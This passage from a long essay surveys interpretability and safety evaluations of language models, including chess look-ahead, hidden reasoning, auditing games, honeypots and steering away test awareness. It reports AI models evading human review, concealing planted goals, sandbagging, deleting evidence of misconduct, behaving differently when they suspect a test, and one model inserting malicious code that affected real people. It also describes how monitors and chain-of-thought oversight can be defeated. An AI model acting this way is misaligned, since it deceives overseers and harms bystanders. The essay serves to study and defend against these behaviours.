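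The limit applies only to circuits that the weights specify independently. A billion of these would be easier to check than a quadrillion, which seems to help the hopeful argument, but circuits that share parts can be far more numerous, just as one sentence of the rules of Othello generates 1,036 patterns. The same commenter expected many short circuits to run in series, with each one's output determining which runs next, and thought that a large enough structure like this could be very good at pursuing goals. In that case, the sequences would matter more than the individual circuits, and we couldn't learn how many sequences there are by counting the circuits.

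Safety training also leaves a circuit unchanged unless the circuit affects the output on some training example. If a harmful circuit is active on one prompt in a billion, a training run with 100 million prompts from the same distribution has about a 10 per cent chance of activating it even once.

### Harmless parts in harmful combinations

A forward pass has too few layers to run an arbitrary program. This is the best reply to the objection that shallow circuits, like logic gates, can combine into any program. If each circuit takes up two layers, GPT-3 can run at most 48 in sequence. Training also weakens combinations that lead to bad outputs.

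This reply works for combinations that occur during training. But a billion circuits form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs and 1.7 × 10²⁶ groups of three, far more than any training run could try. A limit on depth also rules out very little without a limit on size. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, an exponentially large lookup table can compute any function at a depth no greater than the length of its input. Real models are much too small for such tables, but they can store many answers to common problems.

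John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects more generally that a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe. For example, one circuit might work out what a reader wants to hear and another might make a text persuasive. Both are useful, but together they can produce convincing flattery. Developers can reply that they also test the whole model, and that safety training acts on complete answers. That is a reasonable defence of current practice, but it gives up the main attraction of the lookup-table picture, because testing complete answers only samples the model's behaviour and so cannot rule out bad behaviour.

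An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum describes how deception could arise without any deceptive part. In its story, an AI sends instructions to a biology laboratory, and its developers have trained it not to think about deceiving them. The AI notices that long instructions cause delays, but its training blocks the thought that this is because people are reviewing them. So it restates the problem as an abstract graph of points and connections, a technique that has helped with other problems. It searches the graph and finds that it can avoid the delays by sending a dozen short requests first and the long one on a particular day of the week. The AI has found a way around human review, although no single step was deceptive.

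The developers could not prevent this by removing the technique, because the AI needs it for ordinary work. The essay calls the story unlikely and too specific, but the argument does not depend on the details. Avoiding review would in fact help the AI with its task, and a good problem-solver can discover that in many ways.

The best reply is that the story involves a long computation, in which the AI monitors its own progress, notices repeated failures and tries several methods. A current language model would need many forward passes for this and would have to do most of the work in text. Someone reading that text would see the AI working out when to send its requests, though perhaps not why the timing mattered. The essay is therefore a strong objection to the idea that developers can make a model safe by deleting its harmful circuits, but a weak objection to the claim about a single pass.

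### Pursuing a goal without searching

A system can also steer towards a goal without comparing possible plans. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, distinguishes optimizers that search through options from those that only steer, such as a thermostat. Similarly, a chess player who has memorized an opening book makes moves that serve the goal of winning, but other people found those moves by searching years earlier. The lookup-table post suggests that most of a language model's optimization may likewise take place beforehand, during training.

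Stored responses work only in situations similar to the ones they came from. A chess opening book doesn't help after a move it doesn't cover, and a model that wanted to escape human control would probably face situations unlike any in its training. This makes an elaborate plot less likely, but the model could still have a simple bad habit, such as hiding mistakes whenever someone is grading its work. Such a habit doesn't require the model to represent the future, so it wouldn't count as coherent planning, but it could do some of the same harm.

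### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network that chooses a chess move in a single pass can look ahead or judges by the current position alone. They studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a separate program that searches through continuations, but the team studied the network alone, which has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

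This network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares like a token and represents each one with 768 numbers, so the formula for standard transformers gives a depth of 15 × (4 × 10 + 6 + 17) = 945 steps. The actual depth is somewhat higher because Leela's attention has an extra component.

The team started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded puzzles that Leela got wrong, and puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough for those. About 22,500 remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

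To find out, the researchers made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that simple heuristics would mostly miss them. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, but replaced the activity on one square with that square's activity from the changed puzzle. When they did this in layer 10 for the square of White's follow-up move (h4 in the example), the average effect was enough to reduce a 50 per cent probability of the correct move to 13 per cent. Apart from the changed square and the knight's destination, no other square would have reduced it below about 37 per cent.

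One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the follow-up move back to the square of the immediate move. The head has 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the entry for those two squares to zero was enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Setting the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect.

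Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook or a knight. In puzzles with longer continuations, the team stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the square of the follow-up move. This should keep the network from working out what the piece could do there. In 60 per cent of these puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. A probe also predicted the destination of the follow-up move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a copy with random weights.

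### Look-ahead or stored patterns?

A sceptic could reply that Leela has memorized combinations of moves, and the choice of puzzles makes this more plausible. In 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, the opponent replies on the same square as the winning move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Human players memorize many combinations that begin with a sacrifice. If Leela stored such a combination as one pattern, h4 would be part of it, so changing the activity on h4 would affect the output and a probe could find the rook's destination.

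The experiment with the piece heads is harder to explain this way, because a network that had stored the whole combination would have less need to compute what the rook does on h4. Still, Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot describe the algorithm precisely and that these heads probably also have simpler uses. They did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one sequence of moves, though this depends heavily on the position. A network could hardly store every seven-move combination separately. It could assemble long combinations from short ones, but that would already be a form of look-ahead. The evidence therefore favours some look-ahead, probably aided by many stored patterns.

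Leela learned by imitating the results of explicit searches, so training may have compressed part of a search into the network. But the look-ahead does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move the network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead worked much as it did in the puzzles that Leela solved, but the late layers then shifted towards safer play. Of these puzzles, 87 per cent required a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from safe moves, it solved 71.7 per cent of them.

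A network can therefore contain both heuristics and look-ahead, and the heuristics sometimes override the look-ahead. This matters for safety because the network's output may not reflect everything it has computed.

Within chess, Leela comes close to coherent planning as defined here. In many different positions, it represents future moves and uses them to choose moves that help it win. It does this with about an eighth of GPT-3's depth, which is strong evidence against the claim that planning needs more steps than a forward pass allows. But chess is unusually favourable to planning because the rules never change, the input contains the whole position, and training rewards look-ahead directly. A language model planning to deceive its developers would have to infer much of the situation and predict how people would react.

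### Planning a rhyme

Language models also plan ahead, at least over short distances. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

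A 2026 paper from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports a similar result for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model's activity pointed to "fight" as the next rhyme, and the model ended its line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the internal signal for "fight" with one for "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned ending had affected the wording that led up to it.

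Attention carries the plan through several forward passes without the plan appearing in the text. Depth therefore limits how much sequential computation can go into a plan, but not how long the model can keep it. However, these plans cover only a single line of verse, and making them obviously helps a model predict poetry, which it was trained to do.

### Working out answers without writing

A more direct way to measure hidden reasoning is to make a model answer immediately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asking questions that required combining two facts. Because the facts were invented, the models could not have memorized the combined answers. They failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was real.

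Newer models can combine several real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of the two-step questions and 34 per cent of the three-step ones, while Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31 and 7 per cent. Claude Opus 4 did better than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, so this ability does not increase with every new model.

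Going from two steps to three multiplied Gemini 3 Pro's success rate by about 0.57. If every further step had the same effect, the model would correctly answer only about 2 per cent of eight-step questions. This extrapolation is crude, and neither model is among the newest any more. It suggests that recalling long chains of facts was still very unreliable without writing anything down, even though a few thousand elementary steps sounds like more than enough.

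Models can also make better use of the same depth. In separate tests, many recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5, did substantially better on maths problems when the prompt contained meaningless filler before the answer. Earlier work found no such benefit for models released before 2024. Filler gives the network more positions for parallel computation but adds almost no serial depth. In the formula for a standard transformer, doubling the length of the text adds just one step per layer. Two models of equal depth can therefore differ greatly in how much they can work out without writing out their reasoning, and only testing can measure the difference.

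### A place where some hidden reasoning can be read

Hidden reasoning is less worrying if researchers can read it. The Anthropic paper presents evidence that much of it passes through a small set of internal signals, each tied to a word the model could say. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares these signals to the part of human brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning. The paper takes no position on whether models have subjective experience.

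To find the signals, the researchers measured how small changes in a layer's activity affect the final layer:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the list of numbers at one position in the chosen layer, and h_final is the list in the last layer at the same position or a later one. Averaging over many positions in 1,000 texts favours words that the model is generally ready to output over words that matter in only one context. Multiplying h by J and converting the result into token scores the way the model does at its last layer gives a ranked list of words.

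When a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the list includes "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the signal for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, replacements like this changed the answer as expected 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

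These signals account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activity, but they strongly influence reasoning. In a test with 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a separate representation of each intermediate idea and split it into the part made of these signals and the rest. Replacing the first part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for replacing the rest. The second figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also kept the signals fixed.

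The same method reveals several steps within one forward pass, each depending on the one before. When Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the signals for 21, 42 and 49 rank highest in turn, in successively later layers. Models can also do such work while writing about something else. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think about 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied the word "crookedly", the signals for "nine" and then "seven" appeared, but the text showed no trace of the calculation.

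This is evidence against the claim that all serious reasoning appears in the chain of thought, but it gives developers another place to look for that reasoning. The paper also reports that words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared there during safety tests, even when the output did not mention them.

However, much of the model's behaviour bypasses these signals. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the signal for "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The paper describes this kind of processing as automatic. Unwanted behaviour that had become automatic might not show up in the signals. They are therefore more useful for finding deliberate schemes than for finding stored responses.

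The method also misses some reasoning. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers. In a broader test, replacing one country, month, animal or number with another gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. Replacing numbers worked especially poorly. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the method may use the wrong direction for them. Until researchers can tell which, the absence of suspicious words is only weak evidence that a model is not planning anything.

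### How much the written text guarantees

A standard transformer still has to output text to carry out a computation much longer than it can fit between one token and the next. A model as deep as GPT-3 could take at most 8,064 sequential steps between tokens, but about 8 million over a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens. The safety benefit depends on whether people can understand the text.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect people to be able to understand a model's chain of thought mainly because models learn to write by imitating human language. They cite tests in which models that needed a chain of thought to do a task had difficulty hiding their reasoning from a monitor. But a transformer can in principle hide messages in normal-looking text, and they expect that enough training to do so would defeat monitors. Training that rewards correct answers also gives the text a purpose other than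 sounding human. They judge that this training has had less influence so far than imitation, but that it could have more if developers scale it up. Even readable text may record the results of some steps without explaining how the model reached them.

A model can have a low depth figure even if its text is unreadable. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count text as a readable interruption if it comes from a model that first learned ordinary language, even if later training makes its reasoning illegible. They note that the chain of thought of OpenAI's Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models. The cause is unclear, though they say greater depth could be a significant factor. OpenAI puts Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so any increase would be modest compared with what latent reasoning could add.

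The depth limit may not last. Sheffield and colleagues say the open-weight model Kimi-K3 uses a different kind of layer that gives it significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers, and they find this somewhat concerning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a model that could save unreadable memories and build on them later would have no fixed limit on its hidden depth.

### Which steps survive

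A forward pass in today's standard transformers has limited serial depth, so a long, original plan is unlikely to fit into one pass. But planning does not always need more depth than one pass provides. Leela looks ahead using roughly 1,000 steps of computation, and Claude plans rhymes and carries out short calculations without writing them down. A complicated scheme in an unfamiliar situation would plausibly need more depth, but nobody knows where the threshold lies.

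Safety training cannot check every circuit, even if the number of circuits is manageable, because it reaches only the circuits and combinations that its examples activate. Harm may come from a combination of circuits that are each useful on their own. Safety training can still make bad behaviour much rarer, which is worth doing, but it does not rule that behaviour out.

This leaves a conditional argument for monitoring. As long as models have limited depth and write reasoning that people can understand, a long scheme is likely to leave traces in the text, and some shorter reasoning may be visible in the internal signals. This argument doesn't depend on the model being a bag of heuristics. A network that ran one compact algorithm in each layer would have the same depth limit, and a network full of shallow rules could exceed that limit if developers let it reason at length without words.

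## What tests on large models show

Safety researchers often want to know only whether a model has a particular dangerous tendency, such as a concealed goal or a willingness to sabotage work. Since 2025, several groups have looked for such tendencies in large models without first explaining everything the models compute. They have found some, but have had much less success showing that a tendency is absent, partly because newer models often recognize when they are being tested.

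### A goal planted for others to find

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported an auditing game, in which one group hides a flaw in a model and other groups look for it. The flaw concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models and not just 47 separate habits. Finally, they trained it not to admit to this goal.

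Four teams had three days to investigate the model, without knowing what the goal was. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the goal. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the goal.

The game is good evidence that people can find a hidden goal without reverse engineering the model. It is weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. That data included documents describing the biases the model exploited, and there would probably be no such documents for a goal that arose by accident. The game also involved only one model, which did have a hidden goal, so it could not show how often the same methods would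 produce false positives.

In December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a different auditing game. It evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The auditors could not reliably distinguish sandbagging models from ordinary ones.

### One feature behind many kinds of misbehaviour

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code, and some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It suggests that not every bad behaviour depends on its own heuristics, because training a model to give one kind of bad answer should then affect only that kind.

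In June 2025, OpenAI researchers looked for the cause by training GPT-4o on wrong answers in narrow areas, such as code or health advice, and using a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after. They then raised or lowered the features that had changed most to see which affected behaviour. A few features that correspond to "personas", or types of character, had a large effect. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is especially active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising it made the original model give harmful answers, and lowering it made the retrained model give fewer. Its activity also helped predict whether a model would misbehave. Further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

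The rules for writing insecure code and for giving bad health advice are presumably still different. But one signal seems to influence whether the model uses the bad rules or the good ones, so a researcher can predict and change a broad tendency without listing them. This limits the pessimistic argument, because even if no short description covers everything a network computes, one may cover the part that matters for a particular risk.

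However, OpenAI's researchers knew which models misbehaved and had a well-behaved copy for comparison. An auditor with a new model has neither advantage. It is also unclear whether every dangerous tendency can be controlled through a single feature like this. Emergent misalignment may be an easy case because texts on the internet contain many villains, which makes a general feature for them useful for a model to learn.

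Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, describes a related change in a commercial model. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, a feature for mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters was less active in the final version than in an early version from the later stages of training. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model's behaviour had really improved.

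### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that nobody had specified in advance. A monitor is built to detect a known target and has to recognize it in new situations. Many researchers expected sparse autoencoders to be good at this too, because a detector built from a few readable features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples, and so should work better on unfamiliar inputs.

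Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tested this idea in early 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They compared detectors built from autoencoder features with an ordinary linear probe trained directly on the model's activity:

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | Nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not even fit the training examples |
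| About 20 autoencoder features | Good on familiar kinds of request, clearly worse on unfamiliar ones |

Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity did worse on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the original activity, so the autoencoder had lost some of the information needed for detection.

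The need for about 20 features is consistent with many narrow rules, since harmful intent takes many forms and no single feature covered them all. But the ordinary probe found one direction that worked almost everywhere. As with the toxic persona, there was a simple way to pick out the concept, and here the autoencoder's list of features made it harder to find.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concludes that sparse autoencoders are powerful for discovering unexpected things in a model. When researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a dataset for it instead. These results contributed to the team's change of strategy, but they do not show that probes can detect deception. Researchers can easily collect harmful and harmless requests to train a probe, but Smith and colleagues argued that nobody has a reliable collection of deceptive and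 honest answers.

### Subtracting the idea of a test

Anthropic applied such methods to Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortly before releasing it. Part of the assessment used 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, the model can delete files that would reveal its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of the 100, but in more than 80 per cent of them it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

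The score of zero was therefore hard to interpret. The model might have behaved well in any case, or it might have done so because it recognized the test. The researchers could not simply ignore the runs in which it mentioned a test, because it might also recognize one without mentioning it. They decided to weaken the model's internal signal for being tested and see what it did. One version of the method, known as steering, works like this:

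1. Write two short prompts that differ mainly in one respect. One states that the assistant is undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the other that it is having a conversation with a user.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record its activity at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the second list of numbers from the first. Whatever the prompts have in common largely cancels, which leaves a direction that roughly stands for "this is a test".
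4. Run the model on a honeypot and subtract a multiple of that direction from its activity at every token.

In symbols, the third and fourth steps are

v = h_test − h_conversation
h′ = h − c·v

Here h is the model's activity at one position, h′ is the changed activity, and c sets the strength of the change. Suppose a toy model has three numbers at each position, and the test prompt gives (2, 5, 1) while the conversation prompt gives (2, 3, 1). The difference v is (0, 2, 0). If the activity during a honeypot is (4, 6, 3) and c is 1, steering changes it to (4, 4, 3), so only the second number changes. Steering has no effect if c is too small and makes the model produce nonsense if c is too large. The researchers adjusted c by hand and discarded garbled answers.

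The researchers tried 14 directions, four from pairs of prompts and ten from sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Subtracting any of them made the model mention tests less often. Most led to misconduct in none of the honeypots or in 1 to 5 per cent of them, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 per cent. When the researchers subtracted ten randomly chosen features at the same strength, the model still did nothing wrong, so disturbing the network did not by itself explain the misconduct. According to Google DeepMind, the best direction came from a single pair of prompts, despite the field's considerable effort on sparse autoencoders.

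### What the steering test measured

According to Google DeepMind, Sonnet 4.5 recognized the tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic found no evidence that the model intended to deceive anyone, and suggests that recognizing a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. The model's behaviour under steering fits Anthropic's explanation better, because in longer tests the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own.

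The effect also depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned that it might be in a test and never misbehaved. Steering raised its misconduct rate to only a few per cent, compared with over 40 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test only 10 per cent of the time, and steering produced no misconduct. These results are good evidence that test awareness explains only part of the improvement over Sonnet 4.

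Chance may have inflated the figure of 8 to 9 per cent, which is the highest of 14 results, each based on 100 prompts. For the same reason, it can't be used to judge whether the model is safer than Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 per cent of these honeypots. Steering may also change more than one thing, since Anthropic could not rule out that some directions contain ethical concepts as well as the idea of a test. In the file scenario, the steered model deleted the evidence without discussing it, which is unusual for Claude models that misbehave without steering. The researchers thought that steering might have damaged its reasoning.

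A further experiment tested whether the activity of four features related to fake or fictional content predicted misbehaviour in 1,000 runs of an earlier version of the model without steering. Among runs in which the model did not mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Subtracting a signal can thus clearly change behaviour even when the signal is nearly useless for monitoring. Many other things also influence whether the model misbehaves, as one would expect if the decision depends on many rules.

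*Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, a discussion on LessWrong, gives another reason to doubt that test awareness explains most of the improvement. Parts of the evaluation use situations that the model could easily meet in ordinary use, so it can't know that they are tests. One reply called this weak evidence, because a scheming model would misbehave only very rarely. The objection is fair, but it applies to almost any test of behaviour. Anthropic also reports that no features for deception or secrecy stood out among those that changed during training. It describes these experiments as "far from airtight" and does not claim to have ruled deception out.

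### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Steering tests ask whether a model would misbehave. It also matters whether its failures serve a consistent goal. If a model's behaviour comes from many competing heuristics, its mistakes might point in different directions on different attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting the error into two parts:

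error = bias² + variance
error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers calculate error-incoherence for a set of tasks by adding up the variance and dividing it by the total error. It is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose mistakes cancel out on average.

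Suppose a model writes a program many times and passes a certain check in 70 per cent of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.7. The squared bias is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the total error is 0.30. Error-incoherence is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. Hägele and colleagues used this kind of calculation for SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems with automatic checks. For multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, they used a version based on the probability a model gives each option. They also used safety questions, including whether a model would accept being switched off.

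The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. In every setting, errors were less consistent on questions that made the models reason longer or take more actions. Such questions are usually harder, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. However, telling a model to reason longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more, because variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent often cannot undo an action and try again.

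Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions but stayed just as scattered, or became more so, on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. The team also trained small transformers to imitate a program that minimizes a simple mathematical function step by step. As these transformers grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it over many steps.

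Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This gives the hopeful argument some behavioural support that does not depend on assumptions about circuits. But the researchers did not investigate what causes the scatter, which could come from a bag of heuristics or from random sampling of words in a network that follows a single algorithm.

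High error-incoherence does not mean that a failure had no purpose. For a single pass-or-fail outcome with pass rate p, the variance is p(1 − p) and the error is 1 − p, so error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, equals p. If a model sabotaged its task in 1 per cent of attempts, always for the same reason, and passed the rest, its error-incoherence would be 0.99, and the sabotage would look like almost pure noise. This problem does not undermine the finding about longer reasoning, because the longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate.

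Another limit, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that their tasks have clear right answers, so the training goal hardly differs from the intended one. If developers reward the wrong thing, a capable model may learn to pursue it reliably, and the researchers worry that this kind of bias would then dominate. The model that exploited reward models in the auditing game is an artificial example. The study therefore does more to reduce concern about goals that arise by accident than about goals that training rewards.

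### Nanda's argument about deception

A common argument for interpretability is that tests like these are too weak. A deceptive AI could tell its developers whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal computations would be much harder, so researchers need to look inside. Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* explains why he changed his mind.

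Nanda's main objection is to judging behavioural tests and interpretability by different standards. He agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but sees no good reason to assume that interpretability does not. Superposition and the errors of current tools prevent confident conclusions even about a model that is not deceptive. He also doubts that anyone can be highly confident about a complex property of any complex system across unpredictable situations. He uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

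Nanda still wants researchers to study interpretability, as one of several imperfect safeguards. Its value depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. If two methods each miss 10 per cent of deceptive models, together they miss 1 per cent if their failures are independent, but still 10 per cent if they miss the same models. Nanda expects methods that look inside a model to provide a partly independent signal, though nobody has measured how independent it is. He is also unsure how long his conclusion will hold, because a very large number of AI researchers might make unpredictable breakthroughs.

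Many of the replies agreed. One researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI thought Nanda was too optimistic about reading the chain of thought, since future models may reason in a form that people cannot read. The researcher also said that a developer who finds a deceptive model must convince other people that it is deceptive, and doubted that evidence from the model's internals would convince them. Another commenter replied that such evidence could be quite persuasive, for example if a model's activity represented advanced bioengineering while it was writing a cake recipe.

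The most direct challenge came from a commenter who argued that researchers don't need to find every trace of deception. In the commenter's view, a nearly aligned model will either help its developers align its successors or pretend to, so interpretability would only have to show whether the level of deception is high and rising or low and falling. That would take much less than a complete explanation. But it would require a measure known to track deception, which researchers lack, and the commenter admitted that the argument depends on further assumptions.

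Another reply cited probes for strategic deception that were 95 to 99 per cent accurate in tests by Apollo Research, a safety organization. Nanda answered that he would be shocked if probes could exceed 99 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. Even 99 per cent might not be enough for monitoring. If one conversation in 100,000 were deceptive, a probe that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest conversations would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real case it caught.

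One commenter defended a narrower version of the original argument. If a safe model and a dangerous one give identical answers in every test, studying those answers cannot distinguish them, so some access to the internals is necessary. This is correct and compatible with Nanda's view, because a necessary method can still be unreliable. Sonnet 4.5 illustrates both points. Its behaviour alone could not explain its score of zero. Steering revealed part of the explanation but left a wide range of possible rates of misconduct.

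### What a clean audit is worth in late 2026

Models have since become more aware that they are being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5, which included temptations to commit blackmail and murder. In a system card passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company explains that the model often said it was in a test. Because the scenarios were variations on only three stories, Anthropic expected that the model also recognized them as tests when it did not say so.

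For its newest system card, Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable public model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the tools linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43 per cent of transcripts. The figures for the earlier models Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36, 35 and 32 per cent respectively. An AI judge scored the transcripts, so these figures depend on how it interpreted the internal evidence.

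UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that, in the institute's test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The 43 per cent figure is narrower because it covers only cases where this awareness seemed to affect a choice.

A clean audit result may be weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 scenarios of an audit. If every scenario counts, its rate of misconduct in such situations is probably below 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But if it suspected a test in 96 per cent of them, only 40 scenarios show how it behaves without that suspicion. Based on those 40 alone, the rate could be as high as about 7 per cent. This reading is pessimistic, since a model that suspects a test may behave as it otherwise would.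 However, the 40 scenarios may include some where the model had suspicions it did not express.

Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In one case, it tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a developer unconnected to the test.

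In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss almost any bad result by pointing to the model's suspicions.

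A bad result is easier to interpret than a good one because it shows that the model can act this way under some conditions, whatever it believed at the time. Interpreting a good result requires assuming that the model would do the same outside the test. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this situation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the reason, which could be better training or the models recognizing the evaluation.

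Reading the chain of thought could help settle such questions, but this safeguard is getting weaker too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something wrong, and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The most useful missing number is how much test awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic's steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 roughly estimated this for a few sets of scenarios. For Mythos 5.2, cheema found little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction (whether test awareness makes the model look safer or more dangerous than it is).

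## How research groups changed their goals

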